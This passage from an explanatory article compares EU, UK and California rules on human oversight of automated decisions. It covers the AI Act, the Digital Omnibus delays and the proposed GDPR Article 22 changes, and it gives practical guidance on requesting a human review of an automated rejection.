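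The EU AI Act regulates systems according to their risk, so most of its duties on human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include filtering job applications, assessing creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The provider that builds the system | A design that lets people understand the output, disregard it and stop the system |
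| 26 | The firm or authority that uses it | Overseers with the competence, training and authority for the task, and logs kept for at least six months |
| 86 | The firm or authority that uses it | An explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene, but doesn't generally require them to approve each decision. A housing office could comply even if nobody read most of its refusals before they were sent. Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in one respect, because it also covers decisions that aren't "solely automated". A rejected job applicant could use it even if a recruiter had carefully considered the model's output. But it gives the applicant a right only to an explanation, not to a new decision.

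Ordinary coding tools usually fall outside all three articles because tasks such as repairing a login page aren't on the list. Coverage depends more on the purpose a tool is used for than on the model it runs on. If an employer uses the same agent to rank programmers for dismissal, that use is on the list, and an employer that converts a general tool for this purpose may also take on the provider's duties.

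None of this helps an applicant rejected today, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Outdoor Group's *Publication of the IMCO-LIBE draft report and amendments* lists the dates Parliament's committees proposed: 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Parliament approved the final agreement on 16 June 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), and *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the delay has been law since July.

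The Commission's proposal postponed the chapter that contains Articles 14 and 26 and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so an applicant can't safely rely on it before December 2027 either.

### The United Kingdom and California

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", which is how EU courts and regulators had already interpreted "solely". When firms assess whether human involvement is meaningful, they must consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision through profiling.

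The Act also now generally allows UK firms to make significant automated decisions without one of the three exceptions, provided that they inform the person and offer human intervention, a chance to respond and a way to contest the result. Decisions based on sensitive data remain restricted. A rejected applicant in the UK therefore has much the same rights after a decision as one in the EU, but less protection beforehand. UK courts may take SCHUFA into account, but it doesn't bind them.

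California's privacy regulator defines human involvement in more detail. Its rules cover technology that makes a significant decision without human involvement. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

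| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Forbidden, with exceptions | Allowed with safeguards, except for most uses of sensitive data | Allowed, with notice, access to information and, in many cases, an opt-out |
| Early stop by a coding agent | Normally outside | Normally outside | Outside |
| Suspended AI account | Arguable | Arguable | Normally outside, because software accounts aren't on the list of significant decisions |
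| Hiring rejection | Covered | Covered | Covered, but the employer may not have to offer an opt-out or a human appeal |
| Refusal by a public benefits office | Covered | Covered | Outside, because the rules apply to businesses |

California's protection is weaker for hiring decisions. A business can usually avoid offering an opt-out only if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. In hiring, it needs to offer neither if it uses the technology only to assess whether somebody can do the job, and the technology works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A Californian applicant may therefore be entitled to information about an automated rejection but not to have a person review it.

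### Proposals to amend Article 22

The Digital Omnibus also includes proposed changes to the GDPR, which are not yet law. The European Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. For example, a hiring firm would no longer have to explain why its recruiters couldn't read the applications.

In an interview with Vorniceanu (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the digital rights group EDRi warned that this change could make automation lawful simply because a firm had designed its business around it. The Commission's wording would resolve a real uncertainty in the present test, but entirely in the firm's favour. A person could in theory make almost any decision, and firms can't easily tell how much delay and expense makes automation "necessary".

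The change has since lost support. The member states dropped it from their first compromise text in February 2026, according to EDRi (2026). A joint draft report in Parliament in June largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, doesn't list Article 22 among the GDPR changes. This suggests that the position still leaves out the amendment, although a summary can omit things. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and negotiations begin only after that. The existing Article 22 applies until the negotiations end.

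### Making a request and answering a refusal

The request goes to the firm or authority that used the pipeline, normally at the data protection address in its privacy notice. It needs no lawyer and no special form. The claimant in the housing case could write:

"On 3 November you refused my claim, reference 4471. Please tell me whether a person made this decision. If not, I ask for a review by someone with the authority to change it. You wrote that I sent no proof of income, but my payslips were in the second attachment. Please also explain the procedure, the data you used and what would have changed the result, and keep all records of the run."

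The last request matters because a harness may delete its logs within weeks. Under the GDPR, the firm has to respond within one month. It can take two more months if the request is complex, but it has to explain the delay within the first month. It normally can't charge for responding, and if it refuses the request, it has to give reasons and tell the person where to complain.

| The firm's reply | A possible answer |
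|---|---|
| "A person reviewed the decision" | Ask when, what evidence the reviewer saw and whether they could have changed the result |
| "Our software supplier made the decision" | The firm chose to act on the output. Send the supplier the same request, citing SCHUFA |
| "The logic is a trade secret" | Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, an authority or a court has to weigh that claim |
| "The effect wasn't significant" | State the loss concretely, such as missed rent or three weeks without client work |
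| "Your request is excessive" | A single request about a single decision is hard to describe that way |

The last reply may become more common. According to Lewis Silkin, the member states want to let firms treat a request for personal data as excessive if they can show that the sender has "an abusive intention", such as sending many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. That wording would not cover an applicant who writes once about a rejection, but a campaign group that organises thousands of identical letters might have to justify them.

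If the firm still refuses or doesn't answer, the person can complain to the national data protection authority for free. The authority can order the firm to comply and can fine it, though the fine doesn't go to the person. The person can also sue the firm, and can seek compensation if the breach caused harm. In California, complaints go to the state's privacy regulator or the attorney general, and individuals generally can't sue over a breach of these rules.

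A successful request leads to a review, which may confirm the rejection. The request doesn't pause the hiring process, so an employer may fill the job before the month is over. An applicant who writes on the day of the rejection and asks the employer to keep the position open is more likely to get a review while the job is still available. Going to court takes far longer. The Vienna court referred the dispute over the €10 phone contract to the CJEU (2025) in February 2022 and waited three years for the answer.
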